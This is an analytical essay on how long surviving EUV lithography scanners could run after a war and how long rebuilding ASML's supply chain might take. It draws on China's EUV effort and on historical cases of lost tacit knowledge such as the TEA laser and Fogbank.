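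ASML's service and upgrade sales were €8.2 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024. Sales in the first nine months of 2026 were already higher, at €5.25 billion in the first half (ASML, 2026) and €3.3 billion in the third quarter (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). These figures overstate the cost of keeping EUV machines running, because they cover every type of machine ASML sells and because customers spent much of the money on speed upgrades that survivors could skip.

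The supply of parts would be harder to do without. According to ASML's *Customer support*, the company meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours by storing spares close to customers. After a war, a fab would have only the spares in its own storeroom and the nearest ASML warehouse. ASML also reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, which suggests that most failed parts are worth repairing. But ASML and its suppliers do the repairs, with test equipment and drawings that a fab may not have. A good electronics workshop could probably fix a power supply or a valve controller, but it could not restore a mirror.

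Even with all this support, the machines are often down. Chen reports that availability ranged from 75% to 95% in mid-2021. ASML's newest type, high-NA, has optics that gather light from a wider angle to print finer detail. Its availability reached 84% in July 2026, and ASML hoped for 90% by the end of the year (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

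Software would be a smaller problem than parts at first. Programs on site constantly correct the scanner's focus and alignment, and a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter, according to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, in *Financial performance*. The programs would keep working without updates as long as the fab made the same chip. Diagnosis is more of a concern, because ASML's engineers compare a faulty machine with records from many others. Customers also get manuals and software tools from an online portal, and a fab that had not saved copies could lose them if the portal went down. Some service functions may also need passwords that only ASML's staff hold.

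In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The method is not public. If it requires a command from ASML, a fab that was cut off would be safe from it. If the machines instead need a regular signal from ASML to keep running, they would shut down once the signal stopped. There is no public evidence that EUV machines work this way, but a fab's managers would want to know before a war.

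### Where toolmakers have withdrawn service

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western toolmakers stopped supplying and servicing Russian fabs. The fabs kept running, and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that parts for old ASML scanners had reached Russian companies through Chinese middlemen. This is weak evidence about EUV machines, which Russia never had. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at 90 nm and older, on much simpler machines with a large second-hand market.

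China is a closer comparison. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that export controls that began in October 2022 bar the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Those fabs have kept making advanced chips, helped by Chinese companies that already make good etching and deposition tools. Survivors might lack such suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that fabs in China also use third-party engineers and unofficial parts to keep older ASML machines running.

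The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close the gap. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to stop their companies from servicing equipment in the listed Chinese fabs, after which the United States could impose the ban itself. The bill had not become law by 22 July (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026). In August, Dutch media reported that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban (TrendForce, *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing*, 2026).

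The servicing ban would work only if machines degrade quickly without their makers. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected tools would stop within a year. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts only that a sudden cutoff would reduce output at China's two main memory makers. ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally, and those engineers could join the fabs. Parts would be the bigger problem, and Chinese substitutes are weakest in lithography.

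That reasoning carries over fairly well to a war. Field engineers live near the fabs they serve, so where a fab survived, many of them probably would too. The fab would lose access to new parts and to the specialists in the Netherlands who handle the hardest faults. However, ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so the argument about the MATCH Act concerns DUV scanners, which have no tin plasma. Without spare tin droplet generators, an EUV scanner could stop within weeks.

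### How long could 20 machines last?

Suppose a surviving fab has 20 EUV scanners of the same model, all in working order. Engineers keep some of them running and strip the others for parts. The following figures are assumptions, which fit the reported lives where there are any:

- Each running machine fires for 6,000 hours a year, or about 70% of the time.
- A droplet generator lasts 1,000 hours. The 20 in the machines are half used, and the storeroom has 20 new ones.
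- A collector lasts 9,000 hours. The 20 in the machines are half used, and the storeroom has 10 new ones.
- Each machine has ten other vital modules, such as the projection optics and the wafer stage. There are no spares and nobody can repair them. Each module fails at random, on average once in ten years of running.

The droplet generators then have 30,000 hours left in total, enough to run one machine for five years. The collectors have 180,000 hours, or 30 machine-years. The last column of the table gives the typical time until the fab has too few of some other module to equip all the running machines.

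| Machines kept running | Droplet generators last | Collectors last | Other modules last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 15 years | About 65 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 6 years | About 21 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 3 years | About 6.5 years |

Two machines would be enough for a small fab. If each printed 100 wafers an hour, less than half the rated speed of ASML's latest standard model, together they would make 1.2 million exposures a year. With 20 EUV layers per wafer, that is 60,000 finished wafers. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest processor dies, so if half of them worked, the fab would produce 1.8 million working dies a year. It would also need enough memory and packaging to use them.

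Stripping some machines for parts helps most with random failures. A machine with ten vital modules has about one serious failure a year. If engineers ran all 20 machines and never moved modules between them, only about 7 would still work after a year, even with unlimited droplet generators and collectors. If they moved modules freely, about 16 would still work. A fleet of mixed models would do worse, because many parts from one model do not fit another.

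The 65 years in the table is unrealistic because it assumes that a module on a stripped machine stays as good as new. Seals harden and electronics age even when nobody uses them. ASML's PAS 5500, a lithography system introduced in the early 1990s, gives some idea of what would go wrong. Nearly all of these machines still work, and ASML plans to support them until at least 2035. According to its *Strategic report*, ASML has had to redesign obsolete circuit boards, reverse-engineer parts and recover lost documentation as experienced engineers retired. Survivors would face the same problems with a more complicated machine and without ASML's help.

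For the first decade, though, the droplet generator matters far more than old age. If engineers could rebuild each one three times, two machines would run for twelve and a half years instead of two and a half. If they could rebuild them indefinitely, the collectors would set the limit at 15 years, or longer if cleaning worked. Engineers would also have to limit the number of running machines from the start, because running ten at once would use up every droplet generator in six months, perhaps before anyone had learned to rebuild one.

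## Building new EUV machines after the supply chain is broken

Spare parts might keep a few surviving scanners running for a decade. After that, or from the start in the plant-loss case, survivors would need new machines. ASML designs and assembles EUV scanners, but it says other companies supply about 80% of what goes into its machines. About 900 of its 5,100 suppliers make parts for its products. The rest provide general goods and services that any large company buys, and survivors could mostly do without these suppliers.

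### The sites that matter most

Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* names the makers of the main modules, and ASML lists its own factories. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on what each module has to do.

| Site | What it makes | Rarest equipment | If it were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldhoven, Netherlands (ASML) | Finished scanners | Test bays, alignment tools, records of earlier machines | Other sites could make modules, but few people could make them work together |
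| Oberkochen, Germany (Zeiss) | Mirrors, including the collector | Instruments that measure a mirror's shape to less than the width of an atom; ion-beam polishers | No new machines, probably for many years |
| Ditzingen, Germany (TRUMPF) | Drive lasers | Test stands for very powerful pulsed lasers | Some years of delay |
| San Diego, US (Cymer, owned by ASML) | Light sources | Rigs that fire a full-power laser at tin droplets | Some years of delay, and no droplet generators for existing scanners |
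| Wilton, US (ASML) | Module that loads and moves the mask | Calibration tools for fast motion in a vacuum | One to three years of delay |
| Berlin, Germany (ASML) | Clamps that hold wafers and masks flat | Polishing machines for large, extremely flat plates | One to three years of delay |
| Eindhoven area, Netherlands (VDL) | Wafer handler, parts of the wafer stage | Very accurate machine tools | Perhaps a year, if other machine builders survive |

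Zeiss would be the hardest supplier to replace. Its capacity already limits how many lithography systems ASML can make, and ASML warns investors that a long stoppage at Zeiss would in effect put ASML out of business. But lasers and light sources have had a second maker. Gigaphoton in Japan built prototype EUV sources in the 2010s with laser amplifiers from Mitsubishi Electric, so some people outside Germany and California know how to build them.

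Several of the sites are near likely targets. Ditzingen is about 10 km from the headquarters of US European Command in Stuttgart. Veldhoven is about 35 km from Volkel air base, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear bombs, and San Diego has one of the world's largest naval bases. Oberkochen, a town of about 8,000 people, is a less obvious target, but it is 70 km east of Stuttgart and usually downwind. One attack on south-west Germany could stop work on both the lasers and the mirrors.

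In January 2022, a fire damaged an area of ASML's Berlin factory that made wafer clamps for EUV machines. ASML worked around the damage and expected no significant effect on that year's EUV output, but the rest of the factory and every other supplier were intact.

The suppliers also depend on scarce inputs. Zeiss's mirrors are made from low-expansion glass, as are mask blanks. Only a few companies make this glass well enough, including Schott in Germany and Corning in the United States. The machines also contain rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China. ASML began preparing for Chinese export restrictions in early 2024. Survivors could probably salvage magnets from old electric cars and wind turbines and cut them to size, so the glass would be a bigger worry.

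### How fast ASML builds a machine

In July 2026, ASML was trying to cut the time it takes to build and test an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Customers wait more than a year after ordering, partly because suppliers have to start work long before ASML does. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for one high-NA machine have about 65,000 parts and take a year to make.

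Installing an EUV machine takes months more. ASML traditionally tests a machine in Veldhoven, takes it apart, ships it and rebuilds it at the fab. It expected installation of the first high-NA machines to take 250 engineers about six months. It now ships some machines before the final tests, which it does at the customer's site. Survivors could build a machine in the room where they plan to use it.

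ASML has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that by 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. In October it said that its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

Building 65 EUV machines a year, at 22 weeks each, keeps about 28 under construction at any time. Survivors would need far fewer machines, because a small fab could run on two working scanners in total, so one or two assembly bays would be enough. The smaller scale would do much less to reduce the equipment needed for the optics, because making one mirror requires the same measuring instruments as making a thousand.

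### The order of a restart

In the plant-loss case, the surviving specialists would probably have to work in this order:

1. Find the people, drawings and software, along with any EUV scanner, even a wrecked one. Engineers can measure a real part when its drawing is missing.
2. Restore the instruments that measure mirrors, then polish and coat a full set.
3. Build a light source that runs steadily for days.
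4. Build the stages, clamps and vacuum chambers.
5. Put the modules together and align them.
6. Print wafers in a working fab, find out why they fail, and change the machine.

Separate teams can develop the mirrors, light source and stages at the same time, because each can be tested without the others. The source team can measure its light output with a detector, and the stage team can use dummy wafers. The optics team can test mirrors with light from a synchrotron, a ring in which circling electrons give off EUV light and X-rays. Germany's national metrology institute has long measured EUV mirrors with synchrotron light in Berlin. Chemists could use the same light to develop photoresist years before a scanner was ready. Final assembly has to wait for all three modules.

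How long it takes to build a new EUV machine depends heavily on how many teams survivors can staff. Suppose that finding people and drawings takes one year, the mirrors six, the light source five, the stages four, final assembly two, and trials three. These durations are assumptions, since nobody has rebuilt the industry from nothing. If three teams built the mirrors, light source and stages in parallel, the first machine would be ready for production after 12 years. It would take 15 years with two teams and 21 with one.

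Mirrors take the longest because opticians have to polish the glass to roughly the right shape, measure it, remove the high spots with a beam of ions, and measure again, often many times. They can correct only the errors that their instruments detect. The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, was polished very accurately to the wrong shape because a lens in the measuring instrument was 1.3 mm out of place. Cruder instruments had shown the error, but the engineers trusted the better one. Survivors who rebuilt a measuring instrument from drawings could easily make a similar mistake, so they would want a second instrument of a different design to check the first.

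EUV mirrors must also be much smoother than DUV mirrors. A surface with roughness σ scatters roughly (4πσ/λ)² of the light that hits it, where λ is the wavelength. If σ is 0.3 nm, about the width of an atom, the mirror scatters 0.04% of light at 193 nm but 8% of EUV light. Six such mirrors would scatter nearly 40% of the EUV light, and much of that would land on parts of the wafer that should stay dark. At 0.1 nm, they would scatter only 5%. A company that makes excellent optics for DUV scanners could therefore still be far from making a usable EUV mirror.

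### How long it took ASML

EUV research dates to the 1980s. Commercial development began in 1997, when companies formed a consortium called EUV LLC, and ASML joined two years later, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML had a first working prototype in 2001, shipped demonstration machines to customers between 2006 and 2008, and produced its first full prototype scanner in 2010. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV in commercial production in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020.

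The light source was one of the slowest parts to develop. ASML spent time on sources that used xenon before it turned to tin. The source in the 2010 scanner delivered one watt, according to ASML, which was enough for customers to experiment with but far too little for production. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts.

Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that it had spent more than 10 million working hours on the optical system for high-NA EUV machines. At 1,700 hours a year per person, that is about 12 years of work for a team of 500. Survivors could skip most of the invention by copying the simpler optics of a standard EUV machine, but even a tenth of those hours would take 100 specialists about six years.

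EUV also took so long to develop that no toolmaker could fund the work alone. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML to keep it going. Canon and Nikon, the other two makers of lithography machines, never sold an EUV machine commercially.

### China's attempt to do it without ASML

China's attempt to build its own EUV machines without access to ASML's is the closest any project comes to what survivors would face. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished in early 2025. It generated EUV light, but by December it had not produced a working chip. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team had failed to match ASML's size and made its machine many times larger to get more power.

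The electronics company Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers, some of them from ASML. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer's identity. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart pieces of EUV and DUV machines and try to reassemble them, earning a bonus if they succeed.

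The prototype's main weakness is its optics. The team has struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A research institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

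In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a startup that came out of Tsinghua University two years earlier, showed an EUV light source that produces more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of the source's components are Chinese and that the company expects commercialisation to take another three to five years. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, notes that the South Korean company Esol has also made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but he thinks this has little significance for commercial production.

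Announcements like Langdao Silex's are weak evidence. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Chinese local governments, universities and companies have an incentive to exaggerate because positive news brings them recognition and money from Beijing. Reuters' account deserves more weight because its sources, though anonymous, describe failures as well as successes.

### When China might succeed

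In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, which mostly forecasts AI progress, used ASML's timeline to predict when Chinese EUV machines will enter large-scale commercial production at 5 nm. One method starts with the 23 years from the 1997 consortium to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years gives 2038 if the count starts in 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, or 2044 if it starts around 2021, when serious development began.

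The other method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which the AI Futures Project judges roughly equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Production at 5 nm began 12 to 14 years after those machines shipped. If China takes equally long from 2025, it would reach 5 nm production between 2037 and 2039.

Both methods depend on a single company's history, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. They also assume that China will need every year that ASML needed, including the years ASML spent on xenon. The forecast lists many reasons why China could be faster, such as published research, stolen trade secrets, state money and help from AI. It also lists reasons for delay, such as that China's suppliers are less experienced than Zeiss and TRUMPF, and that Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the country's photoresist even for DUV machines.

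| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government (target) | By 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Reuters |
| People close to the project | 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Reuters |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | A commercial light source | 2029–2031 | Tom's Hardware |
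| Didier Scemama, Bank of America | 2025 | Some success, good enough for China | In 5, 10 or 15 years | Nikkei Asia |
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | China is 10–15 years behind | 2034–2039, at ASML's pace | AI Futures Project |
| Experts in South Korea | 2026 | A viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 | Jo |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | Large-scale production at 5 nm | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

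The forecasts are about different events, so they disagree less than they appear to. ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. China could make its first working EUV chips in 2030 and still be unable to mass-produce them until 2040.

### Would survivors be faster or slower than China?

In the toolmaker-loss case, survivors would start with complete, working EUV scanners, which China has never been able to buy. They could take one apart and still have others to run. They might also have ASML's documents and people who could speak openly. Huawei isolates its teams from one another to keep the project secret, which presumably slows them down.

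Survivors would be worse off than the Chinese project in almost every other way. When a Chinese engineer ruins a component, the project can look for a replacement at an auction or through a dealer. Survivors would have to take one from a scanner that a fab needed. China's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and the country has an intact industry to make ordinary parts such as pumps, sensors, valves and cables. After a war, the machinists and electricians who could make these parts might be repairing power stations and tractors.

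Survivors would also need somewhere to test the machine. ASML developed EUV so closely with TSMC that a TSMC division director called the two companies "one team". In the plant-loss case, there would be no leading-edge fab to work with. An older fab could show whether the scanner focused and aligned properly, but its other tools could not turn the printed pattern into a 5 nm chip. Chinese fabs have been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better, but survivors would not face this reluctance because no fab could choose ASML's machines after the war.

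Survivors' biggest advantage may be that they could settle for a very slow machine. A 250-watt scanner that prints 125 wafers an hour spends about 29 seconds on each. If half of that is exposure, a 15-watt source would lengthen the exposure from 14 seconds to 4 minutes, and the scanner would print about 14 wafers an hour. Running 6,000 hours a year, it could finish some 4,200 wafers with 20 EUV layers each, or more than 120,000 processors at 30 working processors per wafer. No company would buy such a machine today, but it could be very valuable to survivors with nothing else. This estimate assumes that all 15 watts reach the scanner and that the source can run for months without coating its mirror in tin.

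The lower standard would also shorten development. ASML introduced its main line of EUV scanners in 2013, five to seven years after its demonstration machines and seven years before 5 nm production. China needed four to six years to reach the demonstration stage, depending on the starting date used. If survivors matched China's pace to that stage and ASML's pace afterward, they would have a slow but usable scanner after 9 to 13 years and one good enough for today's fabs after 16 to 20.

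But a damaged economy would struggle to match China's pace. If the work went half as fast, the slow scanner would take 18 to 26 years. A reasonable range for the plant-loss case therefore seems to be 12 to 25 years. In the toolmaker-loss case, the delay would depend on which site was lost. If Oberkochen were intact, survivors might replace a laser or light-source plant in three to six years. Replacing Oberkochen might take six to twelve years, and towards the upper end if few of its opticians were alive. All these ranges are rough and cover only the scanner, not the rest of the fab.

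### Other ways to make the light or print the pattern

An accelerator can make EUV light without tin. In a free-electron laser, a row of magnets shakes a beam of fast electrons from side to side, which makes them give off light. The wavelength depends on the electrons' energy and the spacing of the magnets. With magnets that repeat every 2 cm, light at 13.5 nm needs electrons of around 500 million electronvolts, which is modest for a research accelerator.

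The American company xLight wants to send light from a large accelerator to ASML scanners in a fab. Researchers at Tsinghua University favour a ring in which electrons travel in very short bunches, so that the light waves they emit reinforce one another. The researchers have reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. The AI Futures Project is very sceptical that either approach will be ready soon, because a commercial system needs far more than a beam of EUV light.

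Survivors who used an accelerator as the light source would not need the droplet generator or the tin-coated collector. Physicists in many countries know how to build accelerators and publish their designs. However, research machines that work near the wavelength EUV scanners use, such as FLASH in Hamburg, typically average a watt or less of output. The most powerful designs also need superconducting parts cooled by liquid helium, which could be scarce. If one accelerator fed every scanner in a fab, a single fault would stop them all. An accelerator could replace the light sources made in San Diego and the lasers made in Ditzingen, but the scanners would still need mirrors like those made in Oberkochen.

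X-ray lithography could avoid the mirrors. In the simplest version, a mask just above the wafer casts a shadow on it. IBM installed a small synchrotron for this in 1991 and made experimental chips, but conventional lithography improved faster. The shadow blurs by roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap between mask and wafer. With 1 nm X-rays and a gap of 10 micrometres, the blur is about 100 nm. Reducing it to 20 nm would mean holding the mask 0.4 micrometres above the wafer, where a speck of dust could damage both. The mask's pattern would also have to be as small as the printed one, whereas the pattern on an EUV mask is four times larger. The American startup Substrate is trying to build a modern X-ray system to compete with ASML, but the AI Futures Project considers this effort more speculative than xLight's plan. The old method might suit survivors making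 chips several generations behind the leading edge.

Electron-beam machines can already draw lines finer than a leading-edge chip needs, and they need no mask. In 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced one that it said could draw lines 8 nm wide. CSIS points out that such machines draw a pattern point by point, which makes them far too slow for mass production. For example, a 100-nanoampere beam would take about four days to expose half the area of a 300 mm wafer in a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Twenty such layers would take about 80 days, so a hundred machines working all year would finish roughly 450 wafers, if they could keep the layers aligned. Survivors would probably get more out of the machines by making masks with them, as the industry does now.

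## Recovering knowledge that was never written down

Survivors would work partly from other people's drawings and manuals, whichever way they chose to print their chips. The best evidence on how far documents alone would take them comes from research that followed skilled people outside chipmaking as they tried to copy a working device.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built one could put together the simplest version in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several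 had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy, could not get it to work, and gave up.

Often nobody had thought the missing detail worth mentioning. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

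Builders also spent effort on details that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, and they worked.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer details, because they were competing with one another. Survivors would have less reason to hold back. People can also reinvent what they cannot copy. A British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version of the laser within about six months of the Canadians.

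In a later case, Western laboratories took much longer, about 20 years, to reproduce Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, traces their success in 1999 to visits between Glasgow and Moscow. The Russians hung the crystal from a greased silk thread, and nobody could describe in writing exactly how to do it. Mistrust between the two sides also contributed to the delay, and Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

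### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons to the extent that making them depends on tacit knowledge. If the designers died without training successors, others would have to repeat something like the original invention.

Their interviews with American weapons designers support this. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the United States had only about 50 good ones in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put all his knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. However, some of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement.

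The history of the atomic bomb is a better test. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Britain took five years to build its own bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American one. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country that war had devastated, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. But the design work was hard to shorten too. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

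Documents did help the Soviet team, which could follow fewer approaches at once because it knew which one had worked. MacKenzie also notes that every country outside the United States seems to have succeeded with its first nuclear test. Survivors with ASML's drawings would have a similar advantage but would still have to do most of the engineering.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US warheads, decided to make more for refurbished W76s. Only a small pilot plant was still standing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records and that by 2000 almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

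Engineers used historical records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, and their version came out purer than the original. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal, the warhead needed one of the old impurities, so the engineers had to change the process to make the material less pure. Nobody seems to have written down that the impurity mattered, probably because nobody had known.

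In March 2007, problems emerged in the final batches. NNSA made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and plants under the name "Code Blue", but still missed its September deadline and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late. The failures cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production. The rest went to a substitute material and an idle assembly plant.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. NNSA blamed the closure of the old plant and the retirement of experienced staff, and said it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* dates that success a few months later.

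Either way, relearning the process accounts for only part of the eight years. NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other projects. It had planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and practise there for two years, but the plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. Successful production came roughly two years after the opening, about as long as NNSA had allowed. So a rich country with working laboratories needed about two years of full-scale practice to relearn how to make one difficult material, and survivors might have to relearn dozens.

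The United States also lost the ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, when its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989. In 1996 the government told Los Alamos to restore that ability, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008), and the laboratory delivered its first pit for the stockpile in 2007. Bynum, a manager there, wrote in 2003 that staff had brought people out of retirement to learn how they "performed their art". The staff also found that a leaking gas line at Rocky Flats had improved the product by letting in oxygen, which a careful engineer rebuilding the line from drawings would have prevented.

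### Where the knowledge sits in chipmaking

A recipe gives the temperature, pressure, gas flow and time for a step, but two etching tools of the same model can give different results from the same recipe. Residue builds up on the chamber walls and changes the plasma. Technicians learn how many dummy wafers to run after cleaning before the tool stabilizes, and how to adjust it as its parts wear.

**Fault diagnosis.** When finished chips fail, the cause may be any of more than 1,000 steps, some of them done months earlier. Experienced engineers narrow the search by recognising patterns. A ring of dead chips near the edge of the wafer, for example, points to different tools than a long scratch does. The AI Futures Project warns that Chinese fabs with less experience may struggle to tell whether a fault comes from a new lithography machine or from another step. Survivors testing a homemade scanner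 in a rebuilt fab would have the same trouble, since they couldn't be sure of either the scanner or the other steps.

**Mirror polishing.** A large mirror sags slightly under its own weight, so its measured shape depends on how it is held. Opticians have to judge how much of an apparent error comes from the glass, the mount and the measuring instrument. If they get this wrong, they polish the mirror to the wrong shape, as happened with the Hubble Space Telescope.

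**Process integration** is the work of making the manufacturing steps work together. A slightly thicker film changes how long the next etch takes, and a hot step late in the process can move atoms that an earlier step placed. No one person understands all these links. Survivors might have an expert on every tool but still lack the people who knew why the steps were done in a particular order.

### Moving a process while the experts are alive

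Intel developed a method called Copy Exactly to move processes from its development fab to its production fabs. Engineers copy everything that might affect the chips, including tool models, settings, chemicals and pipe lengths, unless copying is impossible or a change would bring a very large benefit. They then compare the two fabs' inputs, tool performance, films and finished chips. The method works even when nobody knows which details matter, so copying a working laser this way would have included copying the length of its wires.

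But Copy Exactly requires an original fab to compare against and suppliers who can provide the same parts. It could help survivors expand from one working fab to two, although in the plant-loss case they would have none to copy.

TSMC's move to Arizona shows what experienced workers contribute to a new fab. The company started building its first fab there in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled at installing the equipment. It flew in technicians from Taiwan, where it had already sent hundreds of American recruits to train. The fab began volume production of 4 nm chips in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date. In October 2024, a TSMC executive said that the fab's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan.

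TSMC's Arizona plant is strong evidence that unwritten knowledge can move between countries. However, about half of the plant's 2,200 employees in mid-2024 had come from Taiwan, where TSMC was already making the same kind of chip. Even with these people, and with every supplier still in business, the plant took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production.

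Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has the harder goal of mass-producing 2 nm chips in 2027, though Japan's own logic fabs were at about 40 nm when it started. It licensed the process from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and reported working 2 nm transistors that July. IBM can teach Rapidus how to make the transistors, but it sold its own chip factories a decade ago and has never mass-produced 2 nm chips. Rapidus will therefore have to learn much of high-yield production for itself. Working transistors are weak evidence that it has done so, since a large chip needs billions of them to work together.

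### What a few experienced people can do

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked seven semiconductor experts what was holding back China's production of chipmaking equipment. The experts ranked a lack of people with technical know-how first. The AI Futures Project calculates that they rated know-how about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to equipment for inspection combined. The sample is small, but later events are consistent with the experts' views.

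People involved in China's EUV project told Reuters in 2025 that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees' intimate knowledge. Some of the recruits had recently retired from ASML, so people who have left the industry can still be valuable. Another former ASML scientist, Lin Nan, leads work on light sources at an institute in Shanghai. The AI Futures Project says Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him made the Chinese chipmaker SMIC a global player.

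Even former ASML staff could not make up for the prototype's lack of good mirrors. If the toolmakers are lost, survivors should look for ASML and Zeiss staff wherever they live, including retirees and field engineers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### If every chip worker vanished

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee proposes a more extreme case, in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He says the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Lee adds that he does not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. The surviving leading-edge machines would make recovery easier than in the specialist-loss case, but the loss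 of every specialist would make it harder.

Ajeya Cotra suggests two ways AI systems could acquire knowledge that technicians never wrote down. Companies may already have trained AI systems on it, because automating the work of a Taiwanese technician would be profitable. Or AI systems may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work it out by trial and error.

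The first reply depends on what companies record before a war and on whether the trained system survives it. Fabs log huge amounts of sensor data but guard it closely. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that companies have less incentive to train AI on the many products further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill that gap. The records may also lack the necessary information. If every old batch of Fogbank contained the impurity, a system trained on the plant's records could not have learned that it mattered, because there would have been no batches without it to compare.

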